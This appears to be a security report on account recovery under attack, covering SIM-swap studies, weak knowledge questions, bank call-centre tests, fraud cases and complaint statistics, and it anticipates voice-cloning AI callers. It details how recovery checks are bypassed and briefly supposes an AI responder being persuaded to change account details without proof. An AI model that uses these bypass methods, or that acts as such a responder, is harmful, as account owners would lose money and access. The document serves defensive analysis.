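# Account recovery under attack from AI agents that clone voices

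## What account recovery is and why attackers use it

Account recovery is the procedure that lets someone who can no longer log in the normal way regain access to their account. People forget passwords, lose phones and give up old email addresses, so banks, phone carriers and online platforms need one. Columbia University's *Authentication Systems*, a set of lecture slides, says the form of the procedure depends on the value of the service and on how serious it is for a user to stay locked out. Many organisations offer several recovery routes, such as a phone call, an emailed link and a visit to a branch.

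Attackers request account recovery in the owner's name. If the organisation believes them, it gives them a working login, and they don't have to guess the password or break the cryptography behind it. Gaining control of someone else's account in this way is a form of account takeover. Recovery suits attackers because it is meant for people who can't supply the password that an ordinary login requires.

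In an ordinary login, the user shows control of something the organisation has already linked to the account, such as a password, a security key or a phone app that generates codes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls these "authenticators". NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define account recovery as the process by which a user who has lost control of the authenticators required for login regains access to the account. NIST expects recovery to be rare and accepts that it may involve long waits.

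NIST defines account recovery narrowly. If a user forgets a password but still has another working authenticator, NIST counts replacing the password as only adding a new authenticator. *Lost & Found* (Rao and Sonkeri, 2025) is narrow in a different way and counts only automated processes. The broader everyday meaning is more useful here because a bank employee who resets a login over the phone gives as much access to the account as an emailed link does.

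Recovery also differs from the check done when someone opens an account. NIST's *Glossary* defines identity proofing as collecting and verifying information about a person to establish confidence that a claimed identity is real. A bank does this when it inspects a new customer's passport. In recovery, the provider must determine whether the person asking today is the one who has held the account all along. The bank can repeat the passport check and compare the result with its records. An email provider that never learned its users' legal names has nothing to compare even a genuine passport with.

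### One lost phone, from the call to the restored account

Suppose a bank customer leaves her phone on a train. The phone held her banking app and received her one-time passcodes, which are short, single-use codes that show control of a phone number or email address. She borrows a phone and calls the bank, and an employee answers. From here on, she is the caller and the employee is the responder.

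1. She gives her name and account number. These tell the responder which account to open. They prove nothing about who is speaking.
2. The responder asks for her birth date and the amount of a recent payment, then compares her answers with the record. This is the first decision that the caller is the owner. At some banks, software that compares her voice with a stored sample makes part of that decision.
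3. The bank would normally text a passcode to her number, but that phone is gone. The responder sends the code to the email address on file, and she opens her mailbox on a laptop and reads the code back. The responder has now decided that a second address will do in place of the first. The email provider made a decision of its own when it let her into the mailbox.
4. The responder blocks the lost phone. NIST tells organisations to treat a lost authenticator as stolen, and it demands less proof for a report of loss than for a recovery, since leaving a stolen device active usually does more harm than blocking one by mistake.
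5. The responder issues a temporary password and registers her replacement phone. This decision has the longest reach, because the bank will from now on treat whoever holds that phone as the owner.
6. The bank sends a notice to the contact addresses on file. If the caller was an impostor, the real owner can now object, provided that the notice reaches her through a channel the impostor does not control.
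7. She logs in with the new phone. This is an ordinary login again, and nobody asks who she is.

She might have first asked her phone carrier to move her number to a new SIM card. The carrier's staff would then have had to decide whether she owned the number. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades the staff to move someone else's number to a SIM card the attacker controls.

The automated version has the same outline. In Rao and Sonkeri's description, the user starts the process on a website, the service sends a code or link to an address agreed earlier, and the user submits it, sets a new password and logs in again. Software makes the decision that the employee made on the phone. In both versions, a malicious request can look exactly like a genuine one. A new device, an unfamiliar location and a missing password would all be suspicious at login, but all three are normal for an honest customer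 who has lost their phone.

### Kinds of proof

Each of those decisions rests on some kind of proof. NIST's glossary lists three kinds: something you know, something you have and something you are. The customer's answer about a recent payment is something she knows, and this sort of check is called a knowledge question. The passcode is evidence of something she has, in her case a mailbox. Her voice, a bodily trait, is something she is. Recovery procedures also accept another person's word, as when a manager confirms to a company's help desk that the employee on the line is who he says he is. Reeder and Schechter (2011), two Microsoft researchers, explain that this last kind is appealing because people are very good at recognising relatives and friends from appearance, voice and mannerisms together.

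These distinctions blur over a phone line. A caller reads a passcode aloud, and an impostor who tricked the owner into revealing it a minute earlier can do the same. *Account Recovery (v3)* (Saxe, 2021) compares such codes to paper concert tickets, which work for whoever carries them. A voice reaches the responder as sound, which machines can also produce. A passkey, a cryptographic login key held on the owner's device or synced between devices, is an exception because the owner has nothing to read out. However, a person who has lost their phone may no longer have their passkey.

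Some recovery checks rely on another company to verify the user. When a bank emails a code, it relies on the email provider to have let only the right person into the mailbox, and when it texts a code, it relies on the carrier in the same way. Reeder and Schechter call this transitive authentication. It often makes sense, since email providers have good reason to guard their accounts well, but it makes the bank's check only as good as the other company's procedure.

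### Why the weakest route sets the strength of the account

An attacker, like the account's owner, needs only one recovery route to work. The example below uses invented figures for a bank with three routes. Each figure is a rough estimate, in money, of the attacker's expenses, time and risk of arrest in defeating one route.

| Recovery route | At the start | After a stricter branch check | After a stricter phone check |
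|---|---|---|---|
| Branch visit with a passport | $5,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Link sent to the email address on file | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Phone call with two knowledge questions | $30 | $30 | $900 |
| Cheapest way in | $30 | $30 | $400 |

The attacker can choose the cheapest of the three routes, which is the phone route at $30. If the bank quadruples the cost of attacking the branch route, the cheapest attack still costs $30, so the bank spends money and inconveniences its branch customers without improving security. Raising the cost of attacking the phone route does help, but only up to $400, because beyond that the emailed link is cheaper to attack.

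An attacker may also try every route in turn. If the attempts are independent and their chances of success are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). With a chance of 0.1 per cent at the branch, 2 per cent by email and 20 per cent by phone, that probability is 21.7 per cent. Closing the branch route lowers it to 21.6 per cent, while halving the chance by phone lowers it to 11.9 per cent.

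Saxe writes that recovery must be at least as secure as the normal login, and warns that account owners will otherwise use it instead of remembering their passwords. *All account identity authentication functions are secure*, a requirement from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, applies the same rule to help desks, automated phone menus and procedures for lost devices. *Recommended Account Recovery Practices for FIDO Relying Parties* (2019), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, extends the warning to stronger kinds of login. A passkey does little to protect an account that an attacker can recover by phone.

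A weak route can also hide inside a login that looks strong. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), write access rules as logical formulas to expose this. Consider a website with two-factor authentication, a login that requires two different kinds of proof, here a password and a texted code. Write X for access, P for the password and S for control of the phone number:

- Login: P and S together give X.
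- Password reset: S alone gives P.
- Substituting the second rule into the first: S alone gives X.

If a site sends password resets to the same phone number it uses as the second factor, anyone who controls that number can reset the password and pass the second check too. If the site sends its reset link by email instead, an attacker needs control of both the mailbox and the number, but still doesn't need to know the password.

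When account recovery relies on borrowed proof, the cost of an attack depends on another organisation's security. The $400 in the table is the cost of getting into the customer's mailbox, which the bank does not set. If an attacker can get through the email provider's own recovery process for $50, getting the bank's emailed link also costs $50.

The rule assumes that every route leads to the same access. A bank could let a phone caller block a card but require a branch visit to change the registered phone. The phone route would still be the weakest, but an attacker who used it would gain very little.

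### The two errors

A recovery procedure can fail by admitting an impostor or by shutting out the owner. The false accept rate is the share of impostors let in, and the false reject rate is the share of owners turned away. Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) survey login and recovery methods in *SoK* and call the trade-off between these two rates unavoidable, because whatever makes recovery easier for the owner also makes entry easier for an attacker.

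Stricter checks keep out more impostors but also turn away more owners. Suppose an owner answers any given knowledge question correctly 90 per cent of the time and an impostor 30 per cent of the time, with each answer independent of the others. A responder who asks two questions and requires both answers to be correct turns away 19 per cent of owners and admits 9 per cent of impostors. If one correct answer is enough, only 1 per cent of owners fail, but 51 per cent of impostors get in. Offering alternative recovery routes works like accepting either answer, and adding checks within a route works like requiring both. To lower both error rates at once, the organisation needs a check that distinguishes owners from impostors better than these questions do.

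Both errors are more serious in recovery than at login. An owner who fails at login can still try recovery, but may lose the account for good if that fails too. An impostor who is wrongly admitted can change the password and contact details, leaving the real owner unable to pass the checks. Reeder and Schechter conclude that designers should accept only a small increase in one error to reduce the other, and should instead make recovery take the owner more time. Owners rarely need recovery, so they can tolerate a slower process than they would for a daily login.

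Some attackers want the service to lock the owner out. Rao and Sonkeri consider an adversary who knows the owner's recovery address but cannot read messages sent there. This adversary may get the account blocked by repeatedly requesting recovery. A strict limit on failed attempts protects against guessing, but it can also let an outsider lock the owner out.

### The attacker and the four pairings

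From here on, this report assumes an attacker with three resources. The first is leaked personal data, such as the owner's name, address, birth date and identity numbers. Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption, so they do not count such facts as a layer of security. The second is a short recording of the owner speaking, perhaps from a voicemail greeting or an online video, along with software that turns it into a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like the owner. The third is the ability to place many automated calls cheaply.

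A recovery procedure with a false accept rate of 1 per cent admits, on average, one impostor in a hundred attempts. That may be tolerable when every attempt takes a person half an hour of nervous conversation. It is much less tolerable when a machine can make a hundred calls in an evening, each targeting a different owner's account, so that no single account shows repeated failures.

This attacker starts without the owner's password, phone or mailbox, and has no accomplice inside the organisation. The Columbia slides tell designers to guard against corrupt insiders in many situations, and a procedure that withstands an outside caller may still fail against a bribed employee.

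The requester and the responder in an account recovery can each be a person or an AI system, which gives four pairings. In the oldest pairing, one person calls another. An impostor has to talk convincingly, and the responder has to judge what they say and follow the procedure. When an AI system calls a person, the responder's task looks the same, but the caller may be a voice agent, an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can take actions through software tools. A voice agent can speak in the owner's cloned voice and make the next call immediately.

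When a person contacts an AI system to recover an account, software makes the judgement instead of a human. Security then depends on which tools the AI can use, such as one that changes a registered phone number, and whether a persuasive caller can get it to use them without the required proof.

In the remaining pairing, an AI system contacts another AI system. The caller may be an attacker's agent or a delegated caller, which is an AI agent that contacts the organisation with the account owner's permission. A responder that rejected every synthetic voice would turn away both.

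## Personal questions as proof: what carrier and bank studies found

A knowledge question is good proof only if the owner can answer it and nobody else can. Researchers have tested both conditions by counting how often outsiders get past such questions and how often owners fail them. In the most direct test on live staff, in 2019, a Princeton University team had research assistants phone US carriers and ask for SIM swaps.

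### Fifty calls to five carriers

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) examined how carriers identify prepaid customers who phone to move a number to a new SIM card. Customers need this service when a card is lost or broken, so it is effectively account recovery for a phone number. The team created ten identities and opened an account for each one at AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon, 50 accounts in all. They chose prepaid accounts because carriers open them without a credit check. They made and received calls and texts on every account for at least a week to build up a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants called customer service about each account, always from a different phone, and asked to move the number to a SIM card that the team held.

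The assistants played both owner and attacker, and the team controlled every account, so no real customer risked losing a number. The simulated attacker knew only the victim's name and phone number. All the assistants followed the same script. When staff asked a question that this attacker could not have answered, the assistants gave a wrong answer or claimed to have forgotten, then waited to see what the staff would ask next. They didn't fake the caller ID or ask for a manager.

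Carrier staff asked for 13 different things, though no carrier asked for all of them. Three were personal details: street address, email address and date of birth. Three came from the account record: the last four digits of the payment card, the activation date, and the date and amount of the last payment. Two were serial numbers, the phone's and the SIM card's. Staff also asked for recently called numbers, a PIN or password, the answers to security questions, and one-time passcodes sent by text or by email.

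| Carrier | Swaps granted in ten calls | Check that the caller passed |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment in 8 calls, recent calls in 2 |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls in 10 |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls in 9, last payment in 1 |
| Tracfone | 6 | None |
| US Mobile | 3 | None |

The assistants never passed a check at Tracfone or US Mobile, but staff changed the SIM card anyway in nine calls, and some forgot to check the caller. Lee and colleagues infer that the carriers' software let staff alter an account even when the caller had not passed a check. The lower counts at these two carriers are not evidence of better questions, because the questions relied mostly on facts such as addresses, which the simulated attacker was not allowed to look up. An attacker with leaked personal data would have had many of the answers.

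### Why one right answer outweighed several wrong ones

In all ten T-Mobile calls, staff asked first for the PIN, then for a texted passcode and finally for recently called numbers. The assistants failed the first two checks and passed the third, and T-Mobile granted the swap every time. A PIN or passcode is much harder for an outsider to get than a recently called number, but neither check made the account safer, because callers who failed both could still get through by passing the easiest one. Similarly, an account with several recovery routes is only as secure as the weakest of them.

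A failed check should count against the caller. Suppose owners remember their PIN 80 per cent of the time and impostors guess it 1 per cent of the time. Owners then fail 20 per cent of the time and impostors 99 per cent, so a failure cuts the odds that the caller is the owner to about a fifth of their starting value. Suppose also that owners can name a recently called number 80 per cent of the time, while an impostor who has prepared for the question always can. A right answer to that question after a failed PIN check then lowers the odds a little more, to about a sixth of their starting value.

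Staff nevertheless have an understandable reason to forgive failures. *Call Center Phone Fraud* (2014), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that Pindrop, which sells fraud detection to call centres, found one fraudulent call in every 2,500 among its clients. If two in five honest customers fail a question, 2,500 calls include about 1,000 honest customers who fail and at most one impostor. An employee who gives a caller another chance is therefore almost always helping an honest customer. But impostors probably make up a larger share of SIM-swap requests than of calls in general, and they can keep calling until they reach someone lenient.

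Outsiders can create the answers to security questions about recent calls and payments, though these questions look better than asking for a birth date because the answers change and old leaks don't contain them. Anyone who phones a customer appears in that customer's incoming calls, and on four occasions staff at the three major carriers accepted details of incoming calls as proof. The carriers also let people add credit to someone else's prepaid account without identifying themselves, so an outsider could make the latest payment and then answer questions about it. Lee and colleagues consider this flaw more severe than the use of stolen personal data, since the attacker can decide the right answer.

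Staff usually asked about outgoing calls, which an outsider can know only if the owner has dialled a number the outsider expects. The team assumed that an attacker could get the owner to do this, but did not test it on anyone because the team's own assistants played the owners. In 21 of the 39 successful swaps, the caller passed the check on recent calls, so the total of 39 depends partly on that assumption.

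Some staff gave away answers. One AT&T employee told the caller the month of the activation and last payment dates, then said whether each guess at the day was getting closer. On eight occasions, US Mobile staff revealed all or part of a billing address, an email address or both as memory hints. They could because their screens showed the customer's details before the caller had passed any check.

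In 2021 Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, said the Princeton study had found that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeeded. Lee and colleagues quote the remark on the study's website, but it overgeneralizes their result, which was that 39 of 50 test calls about prepaid accounts succeeded. Prepaid accounts made up about 77 million US wireless connections at the time, or 21 per cent of the total. The team also opened one contract account each at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon and found signs of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to be conclusive.

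### The websites behind the phone number

In the second part of the study, Lee and colleagues examined which accounts an attacker could get into with a stolen phone number. They started from a public list of more than 1,300 websites, of which 361 sent login codes by text. They could examine 145 of these, since the rest were duplicates or required payment, proof of identity or a business account. At each site they went through the steps for signing up, logging in and recovering an account.

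At 83 of the 145 sites, an attacker who held both the phone number and the password could get into an account that used the settings the site recommended or required. Seventeen sites allowed settings that sent both the password reset and the login code to the same number, the fault that Wang and colleagues describe, so an attacker who held the number didn't need the password. Thirteen of the 17 recommended those settings or made them the default.

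Users could end up with such settings without choosing them. Seven sites turned on texted login codes without notice, using a phone number the user had given for account recovery or while signing up for another login method. At four of them, this change was enough to let an attacker in with only the number. Another ten sites recommended a stronger method, such as an app that generates codes, and then suggested texts or personal questions as a backup.

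### What changed after disclosure

The team notified the carriers and their trade association in July 2019. In January 2020 T-Mobile replied that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers, which removed the one check that all ten of its callers had passed. The FCC cited the research more than 50 times in the SIM-swap rules it adopted in 2023. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study, so the table above describes the carriers as they were in 2019.

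Lee, Kaiser and colleagues write in *Vulnerability reporting is dysfunctional* that Adobe, Snapchat and eBay promptly fixed the fault. Microsoft's staff did not understand the report, but the company had fixed the fault by the time the researchers retested it. PayPal rejected the report, saying the carriers had to solve the problem. Sixty days after disclosure, nine of the 17 sites were still vulnerable in their default settings, including PayPal and the payment app Venmo. A journalist's later test, described in TechRadar's *After the T-Mobile breach, companies are preventing customers from securing their accounts*, found that Venmo and WordPress.com still had the fault.

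PayPal's answer shows a problem with relying on another company to verify identity. The carrier decides who gets the phone number and the website decides what the number gives access to, so each can blame the other. Lee and colleagues hold carriers responsible for hijacked numbers and websites responsible for the hijacked accounts that follow.

### How often strangers guess and owners forget

The carrier experiment measured how outsiders fare, but none of the callers were real customers trying to remember their answers. Google has data on both groups. Schechter, Brush and Egelman noted in *It's no secret* (2009) that the four most popular webmail providers, including Google, all relied on personal questions to reset passwords. A year earlier, an intruder got into the Yahoo account of the US politician Sarah Palin by answering questions about her date of birth and where she met her husband.

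Bonneau, Caron and colleagues (2015), in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, analysed hundreds of millions of secret answers that Google users had registered, and used about 11 million recovery claims from 2013 to measure forgetting. They modelled an attacker who knows nothing about the victim and tries the most common answers first. For English-speaking users, guessing "pizza" as the favourite food was right 19.7 per cent of the time. Ten guesses found the birthplace of 39 per cent of Korean-speaking users. An attacker doesn't need Google's data to learn which answers are common. The researchers put two of the questions to 1,000 people through a crowdsourcing service, which took less than a day and cost $100, and the replies were a good guide to the answers in Google's records.

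Forty per cent of English-speaking users in the United States could not answer their own security questions when they needed to, and in France the failure rate was 56 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Account recovery via secret questions is a bad idea*, 74 per cent of users could still name their registered favourite food after a month, but only 47 per cent could after a year. Recovery codes worked about 80 per cent of the time when sent by text and about 75 per cent when sent by email.

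Most of the figures below come from *New Research*, a 2015 post by Bursztein and Caron on Google's security blog. The guessing rate for frequent flyer numbers comes from *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*.

| Question | Owners who recalled the answer | Chance that a stranger guesses it |
|---|---|---|
| City of birth | 79% | 6.9% in ten guesses |
| Father's middle name | 74% | 14.6% in ten guesses |
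| Both of the above | 59% | 1% in ten guesses |
| Frequent flyer number | 9% | 4.2% in one guess |

The frequent flyer question is an exception to the usual trade-off between false accepts and false rejects. It rejects 91 per cent of owners, yet a stranger's first guess succeeds 4.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be practically hopeless if everyone had registered a real membership number, but many people register a false answer. In a survey, 37 per cent of the users who admitted doing so said they wanted to make their answer harder to guess. But people tended to invent the same answers, which made guessing easier, and they remembered invented answers less well than true ones. False answers therefore raise both error rates, and they do the most damage to the questions that seem safest in theory.

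A harder question can also raise both errors because of what happens after a failure. Asking only the harder question lets in fewer strangers but locks out nine owners in ten, so the organisation needs an easier question to fall back on. If it asks for the frequent flyer number first, allows one guess, and then asks for the father's middle name, a stranger gets in 18.2 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent with the easier question alone. These rates use Google's figures and treat the two answers as independent.

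Requiring both the city of birth and the father's middle name cuts a stranger's chance of passing to 1 per cent, but 41 per cent of owners then fail. Google never asked users several questions together. The combined figures come from multiplying those for single questions, which assumes that an attacker who has one answer is no more likely to have the other.

Multiplying the chances of answering each question correctly is reasonable if the attacker is guessing, but wrong if the attacker holds leaked records. Suppose a leak contains the answers to both questions for one customer in five. The attacker would have both answers for 20 per cent of customers, not the 4 per cent that multiplication gives. Adding a third or fourth question drawn from the same records would not reduce that figure, but it would turn away more genuine account owners.

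### Bank phone lines

There is much less evidence about banks. No published experiment seems comparable to the Princeton calls. The few tests of bank phone lines are small, and companies that sell competing technology paid for some of them. The British consumer group Which? rates banks' security, but it tests websites and apps, so its scores show little about what phone staff accept as proof.

Finextra's *Sloppy call centre security leaves customers vulnerable* describes a British test in which researchers phoned 20 financial institutions where they held accounts and claimed to have forgotten their security password. Staff at nine of them accepted other facts instead, such as a landline number, a mother's maiden name or details of a recent direct debit. Like the carriers, these institutions let a weaker question replace a stronger one. Because the callers were the real account holders, the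 test does not show how many impostors would have got through. Intervoice, which sold voice automation, commissioned the test, and its director recommended that banks consider checking customers' voices.

In an Australian test, callers admitted to bank staff that the account belonged to somebody else, saying, for example, that they needed to transfer money for a girlfriend who was at work. Softpedia's *Australian Bank Call Center Staff Easy to Socially Engineer* reports that about two thirds of staff were ready to help, and some gave out a date of birth or an account number. That figure excludes ANZ, whose staff were more reluctant than those of other banks, so the figure for all the banks would be lower. But better questions would not have prevented these failures, because the staff were willing to bypass the questions.

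Inscoe (2021), in *Contact Center Authentication*, a report that Pindrop sponsored, describes nine calls that analysts made to US financial firms as genuine customers. In three they asked to move $500 to another bank, and in six they asked to put a travel alert on a payment card. Here is what the firms visibly checked:

- Five calls required only details such as a birth date, a phone number, a ZIP code, or digits from a card, account or Social Security number.
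- Two required the PIN for the customer's cash card along with other details.
- One, to a credit union, involved five questions about the customer's own transactions.
- One relied on the customer's voice alone.

Inscoe counts only the credit union as a user of knowledge questions, because she reserves the term for questions about things like loans, past addresses and transactions. If birth dates and digits of a Social Security number also count, most of these firms still depended on knowledge questions in 2021. They may also have checked the phone or the number in the background, which a caller could not notice. All three banks that the analysts asked to move money refused to do it by phone, which limited what a caller could gain by passing their checks.

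Large firms were already moving away from the kind of personal questions Inscoe means. In interviews in 2019, nine of 17 North American institutions said they had cut their use of these questions in the previous two years, and six more planned to. One intended to carry on as before, and one did not use them. Inscoe says the reason is that determined fraudsters can answer them too easily using credit reports, social media and stolen data.

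*User perceptions of security and usability of single-factor and two-factor authentication* (Gunson, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) tested two versions of a login for an automated phone banking line. In a laboratory, 62 customers of a UK bank used each version to check a balance. One version required two randomly chosen digits of a six-digit secret number. The bank allows three attempts, so a blind guesser has about a 3 per cent chance of getting in. The other version also required a six-digit code from a key fob, which cut that chance to 9 in 100 million.

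Ninety per cent of participants completed the simpler version on their first call, and the others had trouble only with the account number and branch code. The key fob added security by requiring something the customer had, but it made the procedure harder to use. With it, 74 per cent succeeded on their first call. Nine people had trouble with the secret number or the device's code, and some confused the two because both had six digits.

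This experiment probably makes the secret number look better than it is. Participants had the number on a sheet in front of them, so they could not forget it, and nobody tried to impersonate them. The 3 per cent figure was calculated assuming random digits, but Gunson and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that bank customers often use their date of birth as a PIN. An attacker with leaked data would try the date of birth first.

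### The case for keeping the questions

The main argument for knowledge questions is that they need no equipment. A customer who has lost their phone can borrow another and answer a question, and the organisation has nothing to post or install. Google kept its questions for this reason, as a last resort when neither a text nor a backup email address worked, and never accepted an answer alone as sufficient. *Web password recovery* (2018) similarly recommends that websites use such questions only in combination with other methods.

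A bank's security questions are better when they are about the customer's own transactions, because credit agencies and social media don't hold those records. The carriers' experience suggests that the questions should also be about something an outsider cannot cause. A payment the customer made in a shop is a better subject than a deposit, since anyone who knows the account details may be able to send a deposit.

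Every organisation that asks for a mother's maiden name keeps a copy of the answer, and a customer can't change it after a copy leaks. Owners remember their city of birth 79 per cent of the time, while an impostor reading from a stolen file gets it right every time. Against that impostor, a correct answer is therefore very slight evidence that the caller is not the owner. This is true whether a bank employee or an AI system asks the question.

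A wrong answer is more useful than a correct one if the organisation acts on it. Lee and colleagues recommend that carriers stop letting callers who fail one check try others. They suggest that a carrier could refuse the request for a time, or hold a SIM swap for 24 hours and notify the customer by text or email. Either measure would also delay some of the many honest customers who forget their answers.

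## Control of a phone number: SIM-swap records and carrier rules

When a carrier moves a phone number to the wrong person, that person receives the passcodes that banks, email providers and shops send to it. The Princeton callers stopped once they had the number. Court cases, victims' accounts and complaint statistics show what real attackers did after taking over a number, and some of those attackers never had to answer a personal question.

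### How a number changes hands

A phone number is an entry in a carrier's records that points to a SIM. The eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, which sets out US rules for carriers, defines a SIM as a physical or virtual card with unique information that identifies it to a mobile network. Part of that information is a secret key. When a phone connects, the network sends it a random number, and the SIM uses its key to compute a reply. The network checks the reply to verify which SIM is in the phone, and the carrier then looks up the phone number that belongs to that SIM.

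Suppose a customer's number is assigned to SIM A, in her phone. In a SIM swap, the carrier reassigns the number to SIM B, in the attacker's phone. SIM A still holds its key but no longer has a number, so her phone loses service. The attacker hasn't copied the card or broken its cryptography. With a virtual card, or eSIM, the carrier sends the new subscriber details over the internet, so the attacker doesn't have to visit a shop or wait for the post.

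An attacker can also have the number moved to another carrier, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), a US law firm, calls port-out fraud. Heitmann and Pringle (2025), in *CPNI, Privacy, Cyber Security, and TCPA Update*, explain that the attacker opens an account in the victim's name at a second carrier and arranges for the number to move there. Calls and texts then go to the second carrier. A port-out is harder to undo than a SIM swap because the victim's carrier needs the other carrier to give the number back.

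When a bank sends a passcode to a phone number, the carrier delivers it to whichever SIM is assigned to that number at the time. Automated calls that read out a code go to the same SIM, as do calls from the bank's fraud team asking whether the customer made a payment. Passkeys and app-generated codes stay on the owner's phone.

### How attackers got past the carrier

In the cases below, attackers deceived staff, bribed them, showed a forged document or used an email account they already controlled.

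| Case | Check that failed | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2024 | Photo identity card shown in a shop | No theft from the account, but the bitcoin price jumped and fell | 14 months in prison for the man who obtained the SIM |
| Terpin v. AT&T, over a 2018 swap | Extra passcode, which a bribed shop worker bypassed | About $24 million in cryptocurrency | An appeals court revived one claim in 2024 |
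| T-Mobile arbitration, made public in 2025 | Little public detail | About $38 million in cryptocurrency | Award of about $33 million |
| "Beth", a Lebara customer, 2025 | Security questions in an online chat | About £3,500 | Money refunded |
| "Ian", a Vodafone customer, 2026 | Passcode sent to his email account | £500, and more than £2,500 of goods | Vodafone reversed the changes |

In Beth's case, staff were deceived, or at least lenient. *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, Cavaglieri's article for Which?, describes how attackers repeatedly contacted Lebara, a British mobile operator, by online chat. In one chat, they didn't know Beth's registered address. In another, they said they had lost the phone and couldn't remember the online password. In the third, they gave the wrong digits for a number she often dialled, but Lebara still agreed to remove her email address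 from the account. The Princeton callers also got through after failing a check, though they needed only one conversation.

Beth then saw a message confirming a SIM swap and asked Lebara about it. A chat adviser said the message was a glitch and told her to ignore it. The attackers took over two of her bank accounts and her PayPal account, and kept targeting her accounts for nearly a month.

In January 2024, attackers took over the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and falsely announced that it had approved funds that hold bitcoin. US prosecutors said that Eric Council Jr. made a fake identity card in the name of the person who held the account's phone number, used it to get a replacement SIM at an AT&T shop, and passed the codes he received to accomplices. Control of the number was enough to reset the password and log in because two-factor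 authentication was off. SEC staff had asked X to disable it six months earlier because they had trouble logging in. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 after the correction.

A visit to a shop is safer than a phone call only if the staff can recognise a forgery. US rules let carriers show a customer's records in a shop if the customer presents a valid government photo ID that matches the account. An employee who only compares the name on the card with the name on the screen will accept a good fake.

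A bribed employee can bypass any check that depends on that employee. Michael Terpin, a cryptocurrency investor, lost control of his phone number in 2017, and AT&T then added a six-digit passcode to protect his account. In January 2018, attackers bribed a worker at a shop that sold AT&T service, and the worker moved the number without the passcode. Terpin sued AT&T and lost in the trial court. In September 2024, a federal appeals court revived his claim under the law that requires carriers to protect customer information, but upheld the rejection of his other claims. In a separate case, Jonathan Katz, a phone shop manager in New Jersey, pleaded guilty in 2024 to using his work login to carry out SIM swaps for $1,000 each.

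An outsider with a stolen staff login can misuse the carrier's systems in the same way without paying anyone. Keverenge (2026) reports T-Mobile's claim that phishing thefts of staff logins fell by more than 99 per cent after it moved employees to hardware security keys (*T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). The keys don't stop an employee like Katz from misusing a genuine login.

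The T-Mobile case is harder to explain because it went to private arbitration, and little has emerged about which check failed. The arbitrator held T-Mobile responsible for much of the loss, but the award does not show how the attackers got the number.

The attackers took over Ian's number without having to deceive anyone at Vodafone. They already had access to his email account, where they received the passcode for resetting his Vodafone password and then the code that let them move his number to another carrier. Someone claiming to be from Vodafone's fraud department also phoned Ian, and Cavaglieri writes that this was probably to keep his line busy until the transfer was complete.

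Ian's case also shows how recovery routes can depend on each other. Write E for control of the email account and S for control of the phone number:

- The carrier resets its password by email: E gives S.
- The email provider resets its password by text: S gives E.

If both rules apply, a bank that asks for both an emailed code and a texted code gets little extra security from the second code. An attacker can take over whichever is easier, the email account or the phone number, and use it to get the other. The second rule applied to Joanne, another victim in Cavaglieri's article. Attackers who took her number in September 2025 intercepted codes from her bank and her email provider, and temporarily locked her and her husband out of those accounts.

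None of these accounts mentions a cloned voice, and neither do the public details of the T-Mobile award. Council went to a shop in person, bribed staff carried out the swap on Terpin's number, and Beth's and Ian's attackers dealt with the carriers by chat and email. A cloned voice would be no use in an online swap, and Cavaglieri writes that most attackers now do the swap online, though they can also try it by phone or in a shop.

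### Complaints and case counts

The two main public series on SIM swaps come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from victims, and from Cifas, a British non-profit whose members file fraud cases in a shared database. Most of the US figures below are from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The earlier ones are from the FBI notice *Criminals Increasing SIM Swap Schemes to Steal Millions of Dollars*, except those for 2022, which are from ASIS International's *What is SIM Swapping?*. The British count for 2023 is from Which?, and the later ones are from Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) and *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), and from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026).

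| Period | IC3 complaints | Losses reported to IC3 | Cifas cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 320 in three years | About $12 million | |
| 2021 | 1,611 | Over $68 million | |
| 2022 | 2,026 | Over $72 million | |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | 289 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | Nearly 3,000 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | 38% more than in 2024 |
| January to June 2026 | | | 4,109 |

US complaints about SIM swaps fell by about half between 2022 and 2025, and losses fell by about three quarters. The average loss per complaint fell from about $36,000 to $18,000. From 2024 to 2025, reported losses from SIM swaps fell by a third, while losses from all crimes reported to IC3 rose by 26 per cent.

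The British count has risen steeply, but the size of the rise is less certain. Cifas announced a 1,055 per cent rise for 2024. Starting from 289 cases, that would give about 3,340, not "nearly 3,000".

According to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), cases in the first half of 2026 were 402 per cent higher than a year earlier, which puts the first half of 2025 at about 820 cases. If 2025 had roughly 4,100 cases in total (38 per cent more than 3,000), about 3,300 of them came in the second half. Most of the jump would then have come in late 2025, and the first half of 2026 would be only about a quarter higher than the previous six months.

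The IC3 and Cifas counts can move in different directions even if the underlying crime does not, because IC3 relies on complaints from victims and Cifas on cases filed by organisations. If one large carrier starts filing more carefully, the Cifas count rises without any additional crime. Stephen Dalton, Cifas's director of intelligence, attributes the overall rise in fraud cases to both more offending and better reporting. Cifas also says that stolen personal data and increasingly automated attacks drove the 2025 rise in SIM swaps, but it does not show how much each contributed.

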